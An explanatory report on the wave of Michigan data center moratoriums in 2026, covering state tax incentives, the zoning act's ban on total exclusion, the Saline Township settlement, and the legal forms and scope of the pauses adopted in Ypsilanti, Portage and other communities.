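# The Michigan data center moratoriums of March 2026

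## Data centers and local zoning in Michigan before March 2026

In March 2026 several Michigan cities and townships adopted moratoriums on data centers, the buildings full of computer servers that support websites, cloud storage and artificial intelligence. A moratorium temporarily stops officials from accepting, reviewing or approving one kind of development while they write rules for it. Lyon Township and Ypsilanti voted in the first three days of the month, followed by Gibraltar on March 9, East Lansing on March 17, and Portage and Wixom on March 24. Dorr Township had voted before March. The moratoriums ranged from 60 days to a year. A developer had already filed drawings in Gibraltar, but there was no known proposal in Ypsilanti. All of these communities were subject to the same state zoning law, under which a flat ban on data centers was likely to be challenged in court.

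### What developers wanted to build, and why in Michigan

A data center looks like a large warehouse from the road. Jordan Wilcox, in *Dorr Township residents oppose, question potential data center*, describes hundreds of thousands of servers running around the clock inside. The servers use a lot of electricity and need constant cooling, often with water. Data centers employ few people. Microsoft told Dorr Township that its data centers employ about 50 people per building over a full day.

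*Hyperscale* usually means a data center that draws about 100 megawatts (MW) or more. Planet Detroit gives a range of 100 to 1,000 MW and equates 100 MW with the use of 80,000 homes. People also use the word loosely to describe acreage. Wilcox put Microsoft's 128-acre plan in Dorr Township "on the cusp" of hyperscale without giving any figure for its power. An *inference* data center runs finished AI models to answer users, while others train new models. A data center can be both hyperscale and inference, like the 100 MW inference data center that the California company Raeden proposed at a former steel plant in Gibraltar, south of Detroit. The City of Gibraltar's *Raeden Powerpoint Presentation 3/9/2026* (2026) confirms that Raeden had submitted a site plan by March 9.

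Water use varies too much between projects for one figure to represent them all. The Michigan Legislature's *Use & Sales Tax; Enterprise Data Center* (2024), a staff analysis of two tax bills, cites testimony that a large data center can consume 1 million to 5 million gallons a day, as much as a town of 10,000 to 50,000 people. The developer of the largest project in this section promised to use no water for cooling.

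Those two bills are a large part of why Michigan drew proposals. The state already had a tax exemption for data centers, which began in 2016, according to Quentin Messer's *Qualified Data Centers Jobs Creation Report* (2025). But it covered only colocated data centers, where an owner rents space to several companies. The new laws added "enterprise" data centers, which a single company owns and runs. Governor Gretchen Whitmer approved the Senate bill on December 31, 2024, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Michigan legislature finalizes bill extending tax breaks for data centers*.

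Michigan's use tax exemption for data centers took effect on April 2, 2025, and the sales tax exemption followed on April 17. They remove the state's 6% tax on eligible construction and equipment. The Michigan Economic Development Corporation's *Enterprise Data Center Sales & Use Tax Exemption* lists conditions that include an investment of at least $250 million and 30 new jobs paying at least 150% of the regional median wage. The exemptions run to 2050, or to 2065 on brownfield and former power plant sites. The state will certify no new projects after December 31, 2029, which gives developers a reason to avoid local delays.

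Supporters of the bills told senators that three data centers under consideration for Michigan communities could bring those communities more than $150 million in combined taxable revenue. Opponents raised concerns about water, diesel backup generators and the risk that new demand would bring uneconomic coal and gas plants back into service. The Senate's analysts reported both arguments without endorsing either.

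Planners in Portage credited the tax incentives with speeding up demand, but data centers were multiplying nationally in the same period, so it is hard to say how much of the rush came from the tax break. Michigan Public's *Michigan communities are hitting pause on data centers. The clock is ticking* also cites the state's cool climate and plentiful fresh water, and Michael Homier, a lawyer who advises municipalities, told the station that affordable land draws tech companies to farming areas. By Wilcox's count, developers proposed more than ten data centers in rural Michigan townships in 2025, most of them hyperscale. Many of the first people to handle these proposals were part-time officials in places with very little industry.

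### Who decides what goes where

The Michigan Legislature's *Michigan Zoning Enabling Act* (2006) gives those officials their powers. An elected city council or township board of trustees adopts the zoning ordinance, which consists of a map that divides the municipality into districts and a text that lists what owners may build in each. An appointed planning commission drafts changes, holds hearings and makes recommendations. Each body's freedom to decide depends on what a developer needs from it.

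A developer whose land is in a district that doesn't allow data centers needs a rezoning, which changes the zoning map. The planning commission must hold a public hearing and publish notice at least 15 days before it. For a single site, the commission must also notify owners and occupants within 300 feet. The elected body then decides by a majority vote of its members. Township voters can force a referendum on a zoning change with signatures equal to 15% of the local vote for governor. In a city, if enough affected landowners sign a protest petition, approval requires two thirds of the council.

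If the district already allows the use, planners call it permitted by right, and the developer needs only site plan review, in which officials check a detailed drawing against the written standards. Under the act, a plan that contains the required information and meets the standards "shall be approved", even if many residents object. Dorr Township faced this prospect after Microsoft bought land there in 2024. Joseph Schultz reported in *Dorr planning chairman resigns* that the company had not yet presented a site plan. Supervisor Jeff Miling told residents that Microsoft might win approval "by right" because the township's master plan, its long-range plan for land use, marked the parcel as commercial and industrial.

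The special land use falls between these. An ordinance allows it in a district, subject to extra review. Neighbors can demand a hearing, and officials can attach reasonable conditions on matters such as noise or the load on public services. The act limits officials' discretion by requiring the ordinance to spell out the standards in advance, and a request that complies with them also "shall be approved".

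A municipality has most of its power over development when it writes its zoning ordinance and draws the zoning map. Afterwards, it mostly checks applications against that ordinance, which can be old. The City of Wixom's *Data Center Moratorium* (2026), the resolution that imposed the Detroit suburb's pause, opens by noting that the zoning ordinance already listed "data processing" among the permitted uses in certain districts. The ordinance grouped data processing with software design and other computer services, but a developer could try to read the entry as covering a building that draws as much power as a city.

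### The rule against total bans

Residents at packed meetings mostly wanted their boards to reject data centers rather than write better standards for them. Section 207 of Michigan's zoning act limits that option. Neither a zoning ordinance nor a zoning decision may have "the effect of totally prohibiting" a land use in a municipality if someone can demonstrate a need for it there or in the surrounding area within the state. The municipality may still exclude the use if it has no appropriate location for it or if the use is unlawful.

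Lawyers call a breach of this rule exclusionary zoning. Michigan's rule protects any lawful use of land, whereas elsewhere the term usually refers to zoning that keeps poorer people or minorities out of a neighborhood. MSU Extension, Michigan State University's outreach service, lists the rule first in a guide to the limits on local zoning. News reports often paraphrase section 207 but attribute the ban to the state constitution.

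Under that wording, a town can break the rule if its ordinance has the effect of a ban, even if the ordinance never uses the word. A single zoning decision can also break it, so refusing to rezone one farm can be enough if no other land is open to data centers. Need in the surrounding area counts, so a township cannot answer that its own residents have no use for a data center. The act's definitions don't include "demonstrated need", so a judge has to decide what it means, and nobody can know the answer in advance.

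Catherine Mullhaupt of the Michigan Townships Association told Michigan Public that many people wrongly believe local governments can ban data centers, and that newcomers to the subject all start by asking why they can't just refuse. A moratorium avoids this problem because it is temporary. Officials can argue that a six-month pause, adopted so that the planning commission can write standards, is not a total ban. A staff memo in the City of Portage's *Planning Commission Agenda* (2026) explicitly makes this argument, stating that many communities were pausing data centers while they wrote rules because local law cannot keep them out entirely. According to the minutes of the City of Wixom's *Wixom City Council Meeting* (2026), Councilmember Behrmann supported a pause but worried that it might look like a prohibition, which he said it was not.

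Christopher Patterson, another municipal lawyer, told Michigan Public that a moratorium's length must be reasonable given the work to be done, and that courts have generally accepted six months to a year. A town that kept renewing its moratorium without producing any rules would come closer to the ban that section 207 forbids.

### Saline Township

Saline Township, a farming community of 2,277 people near Ann Arbor, had no moratorium in place when Related Digital applied to build a hyperscale data center on farmland there. The company, an offshoot of the real estate firm Related Companies, asked the township to rezone the land from agricultural to industrial. Most accounts put the site at 575 acres, of which the buildings would cover 250. Planet Detroit later described the data center as a $7 billion project for Oracle and OpenAI.

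The Saline Township board voted 4 to 1 on September 10, 2025, to deny the rezoning request for a data center. Steven Sheldon's *Saline Township Board Denies Rezoning Request for Data Center* describes an overflow crowd and 24 speakers, most of them opposed. Treasurer Jennifer Zink said that the project conflicted with the township's master plan and that the fire and emergency services were not ready for it.

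Two days later Related Digital and the landowners sued, alleging exclusionary zoning. According to Inside Climate News' *Data Center Developer Takes a Small Michigan Farming Community to Court*, the complaint accepted that the township's ordinance had an industrial category, I-1, that would permit a data center. But no land in the township was zoned I-1, and its map of future land use set none aside. The developer's lawyers called the category "mere window dressing". The trustees had refused the project because it did not fit the township's plan, and the suit used that same plan as evidence that the township excluded such projects.

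The township's lawyers told the board that the case would be hard to win and that the landowners would add a claim for damages if the township didn't settle. One resident, Tim Bruneau, complained to Planet Detroit that the lawyers had frightened trustees with talk of a $50 million judgment against a northern Michigan community. The township's attorney, Fred Lucas, had called such an outcome rare but not impossible. After a two-hour closed session, the board voted 4 to 1 again, this time to settle. Supervisor James Marion voted against it. The parties filed a consent judgment, a settlement entered as a court order, on October 15, five weeks after the refusal.

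Under its terms, the project went ahead and Related Digital agreed to pay $8 million for fire services, $4 million into a farmland preservation trust and $2 million into a community fund. The company also accepted a noise limit of 55 decibels and agreed not to use water for cooling, not to expand, and to restore the land if the data center closes. It forecast at least $1.6 million a year for the township and $8 million a year for area schools.

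Lucas called the deal "the lesser of two evils" and argued that the township would have gotten none of these protections if it had lost in court. Bruneau thought the township should have demanded far more or kept fighting. He has a point about the money, since $14 million is 0.2% of a $7 billion project. He also worried that cooling without evaporating water takes more electricity, and a University of Michigan report from that July supports him. Because the township settled, nobody will find out whether it could have won. No judge ruled on whether Michigan has a demonstrated need for data centers or whether Saline Township had an appropriate place for one, so the case is worth very little as a precedent on data centers. It does show that the *threat* of section 207 can push a township of about 2,000 people to settle.

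Construction began quickly. In December 2025 the Michigan Public Service Commission, which regulates utilities, fast-tracked the site's power supply contracts over the objections of Attorney General Dana Nessel. The state's environmental agency granted a waiver for work to start three months before the final air permit, though Related Digital said it had not needed one. A county judge denied a resident's request to join the lawsuit because it came too late. At a later township meeting, which Sheldon covered in *Packed Meeting, Pent-Up Frustration*, residents were still asking how a project their board had rejected could be beyond local control. By March 16, 2026, when other towns were voting on their moratoriums, Planet Detroit was reporting that residents were angry about the construction itself.

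Michigan Public's *Saline Township approves smaller-than-planned tax breaks for Open AI data center* reports that in July 2026 the township board had to approve a property tax abatement because the settlement's consent judgment required one. Oracle had asked for a 50% abatement for 12 years, based on a value of $43 billion. The board instead used the $4.8 billion named in the settlement, which shrank the tax break. It also added a clause allowing local governments to reclaim the money if the developer breaks its promises.

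### What other towns took from it

Lucas said that every community is different and that Saline Township's trouble came largely from having no industrial land. But when the neighboring City of Saline, a separate municipality, adopted a one-year moratorium on January 12, 2026, council member Jim Dell'Orco gave the township's experience as his reason, The Sun Times News reported. The community development director told the council that nothing in the city's zoning ordinance dealt directly with data centers, The Saline Post reported. Ann Arbor Township followed on February 16. No developer had approached it, and there were no rumors of one, according to WEMU's *Ann Arbor Township passes 12-month moratorium on data centers* (2026), but the trustees had been watching the rest of Washtenaw County. Ypsilanti, in the same county, probably has no room for a large data center, according to WEMU's *City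 of Ypsilanti passes data center moratorium* (2026).

The order of events in Saline Township helps explain these votes. A board that receives its first data center application before it has written rules for data centers has to judge the project under its existing ordinance, and the landowner may sue. Sarah Mills, who runs a University of Michigan center that helps communities plan for energy projects, told Inside Climate News that towns should decide what they can handle before a large project arrives. Brian Connolly, a lawyer who teaches at the university's business school, told Planet Detroit that communities without data center rules were being caught "flat-footed". He said small townships often cannot afford a planning consultant, so the work takes them longer. He also said that developers move fast, and a place that wants a data center may lose it during a year's pause.

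In Wixom, the work was slow even without a lawsuit. On November 18, 2025, the city council asked the planning commission to review the rules for large data centers, according to the City of Wixom's *Data Center Moratorium & Ordinance*. Four months later, the commission was still reviewing them. The deputy mayor, uncomfortable with leaving the matter open-ended, proposed the moratorium. The city also had a developer to consider, which WXYZ's *Wixom City Council takes steps to regulate data centers* identifies as Wixom Industrial One, working with a partner called Sansone.

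A moratorium would not itself have zoned any land in Saline Township for industry, but it would have given the board time to choose some. A town that wants to keep a data center away from its farms or houses is in a much stronger position if its zoning allows one somewhere else, though many residents in these towns did not want to hear that.

### The votes

Most of the dates are firm. Nik Rajkovic (2026), in *Lyon Twp Board Enacts Six-Month Moratorium on New Data Center Projects*, reported Lyon Township's vote the next morning, so Michigan Public's later reference to a 180-day moratorium enacted there in May either is a mistake or refers to a second measure. The East Lansing date comes from WKAR's *East Lansing passes data center moratorium while evaluating zoning ordinances* (2026). Detroit's council voted the same day, but only to ask Mayor Mary Sheffield to withhold permits, according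 to Michigan Public's *Detroit City Council asks mayor to consider data center moratorium* (2026).

Dorr Township probably approved its moratorium on Thursday, February 26. Town Broadcast's *Dorr Twp. approves 12-month moratorium on data centers* reports that the vote took place on a Thursday evening but doesn't give the date. A reprint under David Young's name was online by Wednesday, March 4, so the vote took place no later than February 26.

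Reports differ on what the Portage council did. The city's February memo describes two measures: a one-year stop on applications, due for a vote on February 24, and a zoning amendment lasting until December 21, 2026 or until new rules take effect. WKZO, a local radio station, expected a hearing on the longer-term measure on March 24. After that meeting, WMUK's *Portage hits 'pause' on data centers and BESS facilities* (2026) reported that a moratorium had been approved through the end of the year. Watershed Voice's *Portage moves toward data center pause as concerns grow nationwide* (2026) reported that the council had voted unanimously only to have staff prepare the amendment. The planning commission's February packet already included a draft, which supports WMUK's account but does not confirm it.

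| Municipality | Date (2026) | Legal form | Length | Stage of any project | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dorr Township | Probably February 26 | Board vote | 12 months | Microsoft owns land; no site plan | Town Broadcast, Schultz |
| Lyon Township | March 2 | Board vote | Six months, to September 8 | Project Flex already approved | Rajkovic, Michigan Public |
| Ypsilanti | March 3 | Emergency ordinance; resolution | 60 days; 365 days | None known | WEMU |
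| Gibraltar | March 9 | Council vote | One year | Site plan submitted | Planet Detroit, City of Gibraltar |
| East Lansing | March 17 | Council vote | While the city evaluates its zoning ordinances | None identified | WKAR |
| Detroit | March 17 | Resolution addressed to the mayor | Two years requested | None identified | Michigan Public |
| Portage | March 24 (accounts differ on whether final) | Zoning ordinance amendment | Through the end of 2026 | None identified | WMUK, Watershed Voice |
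| Wixom | March 24 | Resolution | Six months | Developer interested | City of Wixom, WXYZ |

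## The legal form of a pause in Ypsilanti

The Ypsilanti City Council approved two moratoriums on data centers on the evening of March 3, 2026. One was an ordinance, or local law, lasting 60 days. The other was a resolution, a formal statement of the council's decision, which covered 365 days but had weaker legal standing. City staff wanted a moratorium that would hold up if a developer sued, while a council member wanted one that lasted a full year, and Michigan law makes it hard to get both in one evening.

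The city is easy to confuse with neighboring Ypsilanti Township, which has its own elected board and zoning code. The township had already amended that code in December 2025 to define data centers and set where they could go, according to Ypsilanti Township's *Resolution 2025-30* (2025). It also faced an actual project, a computing center planned by the University of Michigan and Los Alamos National Laboratory. The university doesn't need the township's approval because public universities are exempt from local zoning, as Michigan Public's *Michigan utility OKs 12-month ban on supplying water for data centers* (2026) explains. The day after the city's vote, campaigners published a letter, Action Network's *Ypsi Township needs a moratorium like Ypsi City*, which asked the township to follow and mentioned only the 365-day measure. Neither of the city's votes applied in the township, which adopted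 a different kind of pause in August, on large utility structures.

### Two votes on one night

The ordinance came from the city administration. Joe Meyers, the community services director, told WEMU that a smaller data center could fit into one of the city's few large manufacturing plants. One of them, the GW Kent property on the south side, had recently come up for sale. In *Ypsilanti City Council likely to pass data center moratorium* (Meerschaert, 2026), Meyers said of the zoning code that "our ordinance is not great." The code had no rules for data centers, and without them a buyer could have applied before the city decided what to require.

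The City of Ypsilanti's *Ordinance No. 1457* begins with three findings: the zoning ordinance neither defines nor regulates data centers, staff have asked for a moratorium because they need more time to study the issues, and the council considers a pause necessary for "public peace, health, safety and welfare". One sentence then stops the city from issuing new data center permits for 60 days. Under that wording, staff could still accept and review applications. The council did not define a data center, so the owner of a modest server room would have had to guess whether the pause applied. A standard clause repeals the conflicting parts of any other city ordinance, which a resolution could not do.

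The ordinance took effect immediately. The city had used the same form for marijuana permits on April 16, 2024, according to the City of Ypsilanti's *Adopted Ordinances All Archives*. Four weeks later it adopted an ordinance on the marijuana chapter of its code, but it has taken much longer with data centers.

Five of the seven council members attended the March 3 meeting. Ypsilanti City Council's *Minutes Regular Council Meeting* (2026) list Steve Wilcoxen and Patrick McLean as absent. Ten members of the public spoke. Amber Fellows, who represents Ward 3, moved the emergency ordinance, and it passed 5–0. She then asked her colleagues to take up what the minutes call the "Alternate Data Center Resolution", which also passed 5–0, as Resolution 2026-046A. The name suggests that she had prepared it as a substitute for the ordinance.

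Accounts differ on why the ordinance could last only 60 days. Meerschaert's preview of the meeting attributed the limit to state law, while WEMU's report of the vote attributed it to the city charter. The charter is the more likely source, since Flint's charter has a similar rule, under which an emergency ordinance lapses on the 61st day unless the council enacts it again. Ypsilanti's council can also renew its emergency ordinances, but it must vote each time. Through the resolution, the council told the administration what direction it wanted to take over the whole year. If a developer sued, the city would rely mainly on the ordinance.

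### Can a resolution suspend a zoning ordinance?

No Michigan statute authorizes local moratoriums, according to Michigan State University Extension's *A zoning moratorium should only be done with caution*. Lawyers infer the power from other sources, such as section 201 of the state zoning act, which lets municipalities regulate land development to protect health, safety and welfare, or the police power, the general authority to pass laws that protect the public. Courts have often accepted moratoriums, so few people dispute that the power exists. But no statute sets out a procedure for using it, and towns have lost in court over procedure.

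The case for requiring an ordinance rests on the rule of equal dignity, or legislative equivalency. Genovich explains in *Municipal Law Refresher* that a council can change an ordinance only by passing another ordinance. Michigan courts have applied the rule since at least 1921, and a 1971 appeals decision extends it to suspending an ordinance as well as repealing one. A moratorium suspends officials' duty under the zoning ordinance to deal with applications, so a council that adopts one by resolution is trying to override a law with something weaker than a law.

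A judge in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan considered the problem in *Tuscola Wind III, LLC v. Ellington Township et al* (2018). A subsidiary of the energy company NextEra wanted to build 55 wind turbines, 19 of them in Ellington Township. The township had already paused wind projects for 120 days in 2016 and then left its rules unchanged. The company applied for a permit and paid $65,000 toward the township's review. In November, voters elected four new trustees who, according to the company, all belonged to a group opposing the project. Two days after taking office, the new board voted 4 to 1 to adopt a 12-month moratorium by resolution.

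The township argued that the board had only paused permits and left the zoning ordinance intact. Judge Thomas Ludington disagreed, because the township had to consider wind applications before the vote but not after it, so the board had changed how the ordinance worked. He declared the moratorium void on two independent grounds. First, a pause on a type of building controls how people may use land, which makes it zoning, and the township admitted that it had not followed the procedure in the zoning act. The Michigan Supreme Court had struck down a temporary zoning measure for the same failure in 1948. Second, even if the pause were not zoning, a resolution could not suspend an ordinance.

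The township had to apply its existing ordinance again, but the company may have won less than it hoped, because the ordinance set no deadline for a decision and Ludington left the timing unresolved.

Towns that prefer resolutions can point to a 2009 Michigan Court of Appeals decision, *Dan & Jan Clark, LLC v. Charter Township of Orion*. Orion Township had used a resolution to defer development and rezoning applications in one area for 120 days, and later for another 180. The court upheld the pause because it was short, delayed decisions without changing the rules, and let applicants ask for a waiver. Ludington doubted that the Michigan Supreme Court would agree. The Orion decision was unpublished, so it does not bind other courts, and it did not address the older cases on equal dignity. Ellington's pause was also longer and had no waiver.

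His ruling is also limited because a federal judge who decides a question of state law is predicting what the state's highest court would do, and Michigan's courts are free to disagree. A town can still reasonably defend using a resolution for a pause that lasts a few months and includes a waiver, but an ordinance is much safer for anything near a year. The city of Wixom nevertheless used only a resolution for its six-month pause, three weeks after Ypsilanti's votes.

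Ypsilanti's resolution would be hard to defend by itself, since 365 days is longer than the 300 that Orion Township was allowed. The city does have one argument that Ellington Township lacked, which is that its code had no section on data centers to suspend. Ellington's code had a section on wind turbines. In a 1973 case from Grand Rapids, the Court of Appeals had tolerated a temporary halt on demolition permits, and Ludington distinguished that case partly because Grand Rapids's zoning code had not dealt with demolition. But a developer in Ypsilanti would probably claim that a data center fit some industrial use already in the code. If the city refused to process that application, it would be suspending an existing rule.

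The emergency ordinance solves the equal dignity problem, but it may not solve the problem of zoning procedure. If a moratorium is zoning, the planning commission has to hold a public hearing before the council votes. Under the Michigan Legislature's rules for adopting zoning changes, the council may then hold its own hearing. Ypsilanti's council held one on March 3, but neither the minutes nor the ordinance mentions a planning commission hearing or recommendation. A court that followed Ludington's reasoning could void Ordinance No. 1457 as well.

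Michigan State University Extension advises councils to name a narrow subject, give exact start and end dates, and record facts that show a direct threat to public health, safety or welfare. Ypsilanti's council set a clear term but recorded no facts about noise, water or power. The ordinance's best protection against a lawsuit was its short term, and each renewal weakens that protection. The extension service repeats an old joke that a moratorium should be shorter than the time a lawsuit takes to come up on the court's docket, and 60 days is easily short enough.

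Michigan's zoning act has one provision for temporary zoning. Under the Michigan Legislature's *Interim zoning ordinance* (2006), a municipality can put an interim ordinance into effect immediately for one year and renew it by resolution for up to two more years. The provision is meant for places preparing their first zoning ordinance, so it poorly suits a city that already has one. A township taking over zoning from its county used an interim ordinance to hold off a large solar project for a year. Detroit Business Law's *Michigan Court of Appeals Affirms Power of Township to Prevent Development* (2021) reports that the developer could not force a referendum on the pause or get an order blocking it while the case continued. But the judges revived two of the developer's claims, that the moratorium was improper and that it amounted to exclusionary zoning, because the trial judge had dismissed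 them without warning.

### Writing the procedure first

*Caution*, another Michigan State University Extension guide, recommends that towns wanting a firmer legal basis for a moratorium add a procedure for one to their zoning ordinance before they need it. The procedure would require findings of fact and limit a pause to six months, perhaps with one extension of up to six more.

Garfield Township, next to Traverse City in northern Michigan, did roughly this in the summer of 2026. Its planning commission took up the procedure in July before a packed hall and heard 90 minutes of mostly hostile comment about data centers, according to The Ticker's *Garfield Township Tees Up Data Center Moratorium*. The trustees scheduled a hearing of their own for August 11. Under the new rules, the planning commission recommends a moratorium and gives its reasons, and the trustees then decide. The trustees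 first used the procedure on August 25, when they voted unanimously to pause data centers and cryptocurrency mining for a year. They can add six months, for a maximum of 18, which is longer than the extension service advises.

Supervisor Joe McManus told the meeting that other municipalities "did knee-jerk moratoriums" and were losing in court because they had skipped these steps (Milligan, 2026, *Garfield Township Issues Moratorium on Data Centers*). Ellington Township fits his description. Garfield amended its zoning ordinance to include the power to pause, which seems to answer both of Ludington's objections, though no court has tested this approach.

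It was also slow, and in the meantime developer Tom Cervenka's company applied to put a small data center in an existing industrial building on 3.45 acres. The township permitted data centers by right in two industrial districts. Township staff found the site plan incomplete, and the trustees voted before anyone finished reviewing it. With a complete plan, Cervenka would have had a much better case for a decision under the old rules.

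Other townships used legal forms between Garfield's and Ypsilanti's. York Township, south of Ann Arbor, adopted a six-month moratorium as an ordinary ordinance, with readings on February 10 and March 10, according to The Sun Times News' *York Charter Twp* (2026). Fruitland Township, in western Michigan, made its pause an article of the zoning ordinance. Its *Data Center Moratorium Ordinance* (2026) lets the board extend the pause by resolution, and such an extension is easier to defend because an ordinance authorizes it.

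Kalamazoo first adopted its pause by resolution, then moved to add it to the zoning code. Its planning commission held a hearing on September 3 (Dunmire, 2026, *Kalamazoo works to add data center moratorium to zoning code*). Bobby Durkee, the assistant city planner, said the earlier action was just a resolution and that putting the pause into the zoning code "ensures that it's enforceable" (McNeill, 2026, *Kalamazoo city commission approves data center moratorium*). Ypsilanti could have done the same but kept renewing its 60-day ordinance instead. The 60 days gave its planning commission enough time to give notice, hold a hearing and recommend a year-long pause as a zoning amendment.

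### The renewals

The first emergency ordinance expired at the start of May. Fellows said on September 1 that the city had continued to extend the moratorium and could keep doing so until March 2027, when the 365-day resolution ends. *Ypsilanti City Council continues data center moratorium discussion* (2026), in Eastern Michigan University's student newspaper, The Eastern Echo, reports her remarks. The area's water utility had already adopted its own pause on serving data centers when the council endorsed that pause in May, according to The Eastern Echo's *Ypsilanti City Council votes in support of YCUA data center moratorium* (2026).

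The council considered another 60-day ordinance on September 1. Six months after the first vote, the zoning code still did not define a data center, according to WEMU's *Ypsilanti City Council set to address potential moratorium on data centers* (2026). City manager Andrew Hellenga said the 60 days would let the council and the planning commission finish the zoning update. The council amended the ordinance and passed it on first reading.

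The council had adopted the March version in a single evening, but WEMU's *Emergency data center moratorium one step closer to passage* reports that this time the ordinance needed a second reading before it became law. If the earlier ordinances ran back to back, the third expired around August 30, and the city had only its resolution to rely on until the second reading.

McLean, who had missed the March vote, admitted to WEMU that the ordinance had little practical effect. He complained that the state had "straightjacketed its cities" by limiting their power to restrict data centers. The ordinance had little immediate effect because no developer had a permit application for the city to delay. It was more of a precaution against whoever bought the GW Kent plant.

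Fellows wanted to continue the pause until residents were confident that the city had a good legislative strategy. She thought people had worried too much about the legal risk of not making room for data centers quickly and too little about the environment and other long-term effects. Many residents at the meeting wanted the council to go further. Quanzelle Wyatt suggested 80 or 120 days and said the length didn't really matter to her as long as the city never got a data center. The council cannot promise that under section 207, the state's rule against total bans. Renewing the pause indefinitely is also risky because a judge could add up Ypsilanti's 60-day ordinances. Ludington did the same when he assessed Ellington Township's pause, counting the earlier 120-day moratorium along with it.

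The council was due to consider the permanent rules on September 15, as a zoning amendment that would allow data centers somewhere in the city. (The Eastern Echo calls it a "tax amendment", almost certainly a slip for "text amendment".) Fellows wanted a task force or committee so that the public could help write the amendment. Desirae Simmons, another council member, wanted to meet residents first. On September 1 the council unanimously changed the September 15 item to a presentation and discussion, with no vote.

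By September 28 the council had discussed the possible ordinance, according to The Eastern Echo's *Ypsilanti officials consider data center ordinance proposal* (2026). No vote on it had been reported by early December, when the resolution had three months left to run. A 60-day ordinance adopted on September 15 would have expired in mid-November, and no report of another renewal had appeared either.

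## The scope of a pause in Portage and elsewhere

A moratorium stops only what its text covers. Ypsilanti's emergency ordinance covered data centers and left city staff to decide what counted as one. Portage, a city just south of Kalamazoo, paused both data centers and battery energy storage facilities, which store electricity in large batteries and return it to the grid. Its officials have far more control over data centers than over batteries, because a 2023 state law lets developers of large batteries bypass local officials. Ypsilanti Township officials could not use zoning against the project they most wanted to stop, so they targeted its water and power instead.

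### Two ordinances in Portage

Nobody had proposed a data center or a battery facility in Portage when the council took up the pause. City officials told WKZO they wanted a head start because plans for such projects were appearing in nearby communities. Peter Dame, the city's chief development officer, said residents had asked for the pause.

In a February memo to the Portage Planning Commission, Dame (2026) placed the city's two measures in different parts of its code. The one-year stop on applications would be a general city ordinance, while the pause lasting until December 21 would amend the zoning article. For the zoning amendment, the city published a notice in the Kalamazoo Gazette and scheduled a planning commission hearing. A federal judge had voided Ellington Township's pause on wind turbines partly because the township had not followed the state's zoning procedure. Portage's council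 was due to vote on the general ordinance a month before its own hearing on the zoning amendment, so the ordinance could stop applications in the meantime. A developer could have argued that the general ordinance was really a zoning measure, but that argument would matter much less once the amendment passed.

WMUK reported that the Portage council gave its moratorium final approval on March 24, while Watershed Voice reported that it did not. Later reports support WMUK's account. In June, *Kalamazoo County's Texas Township enacts 12-month data center moratorium* (Delaney, 2026) listed Portage among the places that had already adopted a pause. *Portage may have to extend data center moratorium* (McNeill, 2026) dated the start of a one-year moratorium to the council's approval in March.

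Cheryl Lathrop, a resident who spoke to the council, was worried about electricity rates. WMUK reported that her monthly energy bill was just under $145, although she used 37% less than an energy-efficient home, and that she asked what families with several children would pay if data centers drove bills up. Her concern is reasonable, but a pause in Portage does little to address it. Michigan's utilities generally charge households the same rates across a service territory, so a data center elsewhere in the territory could affect her bill as much as one in Portage.

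On September 22, Dame told the council that the city might have to extend the pause. Its template for an ordinance needed work, and the planning commission first had to finish redrawing the city's industrial and commercial zoning. Until then, Dame said, the city wouldn't know where to put the facilities. This order is sensible, since Saline Township got into trouble for having an industrial category with no land in it, but it is slow. McNeill reported that the draft zoning changes alone would take at least a couple of months to be approved. Without an extension, the zoning pause would lapse on December 21 under the schedule in Dame's memo, and the city would be relying on the general ordinance, which is easier to challenge.

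### Why a city would pause batteries too

A battery storage facility charges when electricity is plentiful and discharges when the grid is short of power. Besides the battery cells, it needs circuit breakers, transformers, cables and sometimes towers. Most new facilities use lithium-ion cells, and a cell that overheats can heat the cells around it and give off flammable gas.

Some Portage residents raised the risk of fire, and supporters of the technology answered that current safety rules had reduced it. *Ordinance No. 2024-3* (2024), from White Oak Township, a rural community near Lansing, gives an idea of what such rules involve. It describes an electronic management system that tracks the voltage and temperature of each battery module, checks for combustible gas and fire, and can shut the facility down. Such a system addresses the residents' concern fairly directly, though this is more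 a reason to write safety rules than to go without them.

Other objections were about the landscape. Katie Schneider, a pumpkin farmer in Oshtemo Township, west of Kalamazoo, learned about battery storage at a township meeting while asking for permission to run hayrides, then rallied her neighbors. "We're not against the low emission energy projects," she told FOX 17 in *Kalamazoo area communities work to address potential large-scale energy storage projects*, but she called batteries "a whole different animal" from wind and solar. No one had applied to build a battery facility in the township.

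Dame's memo treats batteries and data centers together because both were spreading quickly in Michigan with help from state policy, both employ few people, and both had drawn vocal opposition in places with no rules for them. Marengo Township's *Data Center Moratorium* (2026), from Calhoun County, lists battery storage among the typical parts of a data center, along with power and cooling systems. A pause on data centers alone therefore stops the batteries inside them, but a developer can still apply to build a standalone battery facility that serves the grid.

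Comstock Township, just east of Kalamazoo, dealt with batteries and data centers one at a time. *Ordinance 552 Moratorium* (2025) paused large battery projects, including hybrids that combined several energy types and exceeded 50 MW in total. The pause was to end on December 31, 2025, or when new zoning took effect. The township met that deadline in December with the *Battery Energy Storage System Ordinance* (2025), which sets requirements for building, running and removing the batteries. The board adopted *An Ordinance to Enact a Temporary Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026) on March 16, eight days before Portage's hearing. The board could leave batteries out of it because the township already had rules for them.

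Meridian Township, next to East Lansing, paused both uses through separate measures. On May 19, 2026, its board adopted a six-month moratorium on each use, with the option of extending them. Separate moratoriums let a board lift one pause when its rules are ready and keep the other. Supervisor Scott Hendrickson said the township had no proposals and would probably never get a data center because it had little suitable industrial land, according to WKAR's *Meridian Township board takes next steps to adopt data center moratorium* (2026). Trustee Peter Trezise gave a more general reason: "we don't know what we don't know."

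Richland Township, northeast of Kalamazoo, approved temporary bans on both uses in November, as Penn (2026) reported in *Richland Township approves temporary bans on new data centers*. Allendale Township, near Grand Rapids, considered a one-year pause that would also have covered large solar and wind farms, according to WKAR's *Meridian Township is officially putting a pause on any data centers* (2026).

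### What Public Act 233 leaves to a town

Public Act 233 of 2023 removes most local control over the largest of these energy projects. It covers battery storage facilities that can both deliver at least 50 MW and discharge at least 200 megawatt-hours (MWh), the energy 50 MW supplies over four hours. It also covers solar farms of at least 50 MW and wind farms of at least 100 MW.

The developer of a project that big can apply directly to the Michigan Public Service Commission, the state's utility regulator, if the municipality has no ordinance compatible with the act. A compatible ordinance has requirements no stricter than the state's. If the municipality has one, the developer applies there first, but can still go to the state if local officials reject a project that meets the standards or fail to decide within 120 days, a deadline the two sides can agree to extend.

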